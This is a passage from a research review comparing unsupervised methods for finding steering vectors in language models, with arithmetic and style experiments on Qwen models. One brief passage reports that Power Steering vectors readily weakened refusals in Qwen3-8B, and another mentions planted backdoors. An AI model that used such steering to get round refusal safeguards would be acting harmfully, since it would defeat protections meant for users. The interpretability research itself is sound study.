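The strengths may have had the opposite effect. If all vectors had length 1 before scaling, the longest added vector had length 25 for all three methods, at layer 7 for MELBO and Power Steering and at layer 22 for CAA. Activations usually grow with depth, as the MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B did, so a vector of the same length would be a larger disturbance at layer 7. This alone could produce stronger steering and more unclear answers, the two differences that Ayyub found. A comparison at equal rates of unclear answers would be more informative. Heyman and Vandeputte did something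 similar by setting each vector's strength to reach the same coherence score.

All the methods shifted the middle of the distribution of logit differences, but for a substantial share of questions the unwanted answer still had the higher logit. Some of these questions may have moved in the right direction but not far enough, in which case stronger steering would fix them. Others may have moved in the wrong direction, as about a third of questions did in Braun's tests of CAA, and stronger steering would make them worse. Fitting a slope for each question, as Tan and colleagues did, would distinguish the two cases.

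Finally, Ayyub thinks Qwen3 models very likely saw these question sets in training. If so, a vector could be acting partly on the model's memory of the questions. This would affect all three methods, but not necessarily equally.

### Arithmetic with Qwen3-1.7B-Base

MELBO's clearest result was a vector that made a small Qwen model write out its working, which raised its accuracy from 11% to 63%. Ayyub repeated the test with Power Steering on a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the same kind of prompt, a product of two sums. Without a vector, the model guessed and was right about 6% of the time. Ayyub computed vectors for all 378 pairs of layers and generated answers with them. The best one, from source layer 7 and target layer 25, raised accuracy to 90%. With it, the model computed both sums, then multiplied them.

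If the map kept 12 vectors per pair, as it did for Qwen3-8B, this vector was the best of more than 4,500. The highest score among so many tends to be partly luck. When Ayyub retested the vector on problems of the same kind, it scored 80%, still a very large gain. The second vector in the table came from source layer 9 and target layer 18.

| Problems | No vector | Layers 7 and 25 | Layers 9 and 18 |
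|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the prompt | 7.5% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0.0% | 71.2% | 68.8% |
| Three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Several operations in a row | 11.2% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| Word problems, easy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Word problems, hard | 79.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% |

Both vectors also worked well on other problems that assign numbers to variables. The model already multiplies correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vectors didn't teach it arithmetic. Its score of zero on two-digit addition must have another cause, probably its habit of answering immediately. Ayyub suggests that the vectors help the model parse the format.

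This would also explain why they did nothing for word problems, where the unsteered model already does well and presumably works step by step. On the hard ones, the vectors made results worse. If that row covers 100 problems, as the round percentages suggest, the fall from 79% to 68% is within about two standard errors and may be partly chance, but the fall to 54% is outside that range. Ayyub suspects the cause is the steering strength, which was tuned on the variable problems and then kept fixed. A lower strength might prevent the damage, but it might also reduce the gains in the rows above.

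The results also depend on the sampling method. Ayyub sampled at a temperature of 0.7. When the model always took the most probable token instead, the effect of steering sometimes disappeared and the model went back to guessing. So on some problems, the vectors probably made a worked answer more likely without making it the most likely one.

### How much the directions occur naturally

One objection to MELBO was that it may push a model into states that no prompt would produce. Ayyub checked whether the arithmetic directions appear in the unsteered model's activations. For the MLP's output at the last token of a prompt (what that part of the layer adds to the residual stream), Ayyub measured the size of the component along the steering vector and divided it by the typical component along a random direction. A ratio of 1 means that the vector is no more present than expected by chance.

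| Vector | Same kind as the prompt | Several operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems | Prompts without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 7 and 25, useful | 3.68 | 2.97 | 2.79 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Layers 7 and 25, top singular vector | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.33 |
| Layers 9 and 18, useful | 2.18 | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 5.37 |
| Layers 9 and 18, top singular vector | 0.20 | 1.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

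Ayyub concludes that the useful vector from layers 7 and 25 is specific to arithmetic and that the one from layers 9 and 18 reflects a more general question-answering mode. The texts partly fit this, since the first vector produced terse calculations and the second fuller explanations.

The ratios correspond to small cosine similarities. The model has 2,048 entries per token, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with an activation. A ratio of 3.68 means a cosine similarity of about 0.08, so the direction accounts for less than 1% of the activation's squared length. A random direction would exceed a ratio of 2 about once in 10 or 20 tries. The figures for the vector from layers 9 and 18 on mathematics could therefore be due to chance, while those for layers 7 and 25 probably are not.

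The test also does not account for sign, so a large component could mean that the unsteered activation points along the vector, or that it points the opposite way and steering reverses it. Steering strengthens something the model is already doing only in the first case. Repeating the measurement with signs, on prompts where the unsteered model does work step by step, would settle this.

The top singular vectors didn't help with arithmetic, but they give a little evidence for MELBO's premise that a direction can have a large effect on later layers while being nearly absent from ordinary activations. The top singular vector for layers 7 and 25 has the largest linear effect on the target layer of any direction, yet its ratio on arithmetic prompts is only 0.21 to 0.35.

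### Why a linear method kept up with MELBO

The near-tie is surprising because Mack and Turner found in *Deep causal transcoding* that the exact linear fit, which uses the Jacobian's singular vectors as Power Steering does, did worst of the four versions of DCT by a wide margin. They also had the impression that even their better linear version missed qualitatively interesting vectors, such as the one for music theory.

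One difference is that DCT averages the changes over tokens before measuring their size, while Power Steering, like MELBO, adds up the sizes of the changes. A direction whose effects cancel across tokens could therefore rank near the top in Power Steering but be missing from the linear DCT results. This can't be the whole explanation, because exponential DCT also averages and did well.

The behaviours tested don't seem to explain the disagreement either. Mack and Turner tested refusal, and Power Steering's vectors readily weakened refusals in Qwen3-8B. But Ayyub searched every pair of layers, while Mack and Turner used only layers 10 and 20 of an older model, with one calibrated vector length for all versions. Running Power Steering on Mack and Turner's model and layers would be a direct test.

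MELBO may also have behaved almost linearly in this comparison. Its best vector approaches the top singular vector as the length $R$ shrinks, so a search with a modest $R$ would give similar results. Ayyub found that the two methods' vectors had much higher cosine similarities than chance, which is consistent with this explanation. A MELBO author had earlier tried only the first few directions from a similar calculation, and Ayyub's vector 9 suggests that this attempt may have stopped too early.

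Other evidence shows that linear predictions can work well at ordinary steering strengths. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used averaged Jacobians to build a vector for each of 300 words and added each one halfway through the layers of 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, 92% to 100% of the vectors made their word the most probable of 1,500 candidates. Linear predictions of how the other words' probabilities would shift had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured shifts, compared with at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled.

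The exception was Qwen3-8B, where only 52% of the words ranked first with steering at mid-depth. This rose to 98.7% at 73% of the model's depth, where fewer layers remain to distort the effect. MELBO and Power Steering worked across 25 layers of Qwen3-14B, so the linear prediction was probably less accurate there. The prediction only had to give a useful direction, though, because Ayyub set the strength by experiment.

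### Style directions from repeated sampling

All the unsupervised methods so far need gradients, but some behaviours vary enough between answers that a researcher can find a direction without gradients. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) had a model answer the same prompt 30 times with high randomness. They averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer's tokens, applied principal component analysis to the 30 averages, and used the two directions of greatest variation as steering vectors. To name a direction, they generated one text with the vector added and one with it subtracted, then asked a Llama model for a single word describing the difference in style.

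For 20 prompts, eight people listed the style controls they wanted, such as a formality slider. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched a request, and the directions covered 43.6% of each person's requests. The maximum possible coverage was about 52%, because there were only two directions per prompt. In a second stage, people rated 75.6% of the labels as mostly or highly accurate descriptions of the texts.

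The criterion for a match was loose. Two labels counted as the same if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65, so "sarcasm" matched "snarkiness". Eight people with about four requests each also give a label many chances to match. A version of the method using embeddings of the texts instead of the model's activations matched 38.4% of the time, mostly by picking up features such as length. DeepSeek-7B-Chat scored 35.3%, because its answers varied more in formatting than in style. These two figures are probably a better baseline than zero, and Qwen's 72.8% is well above both.

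Unlike MELBO and Power Steering, this search picks the directions in which the model's own answers vary, so it can't find a behaviour that never appears in 30 samples, such as a planted backdoor. It also doesn't measure how much a direction changes later computation, although little computation remains after the second-to-last layer.

Mallavarapu and Gu present the method as a way to discover controls and didn't systematically measure how well the vectors steer. In their preliminary tests, contrastive vectors had stronger effects. They suggest using sampling to find which styles matter for a prompt, then extracting a vector for each style from contrasting examples. This would use the unsupervised step only to choose which styles to target.
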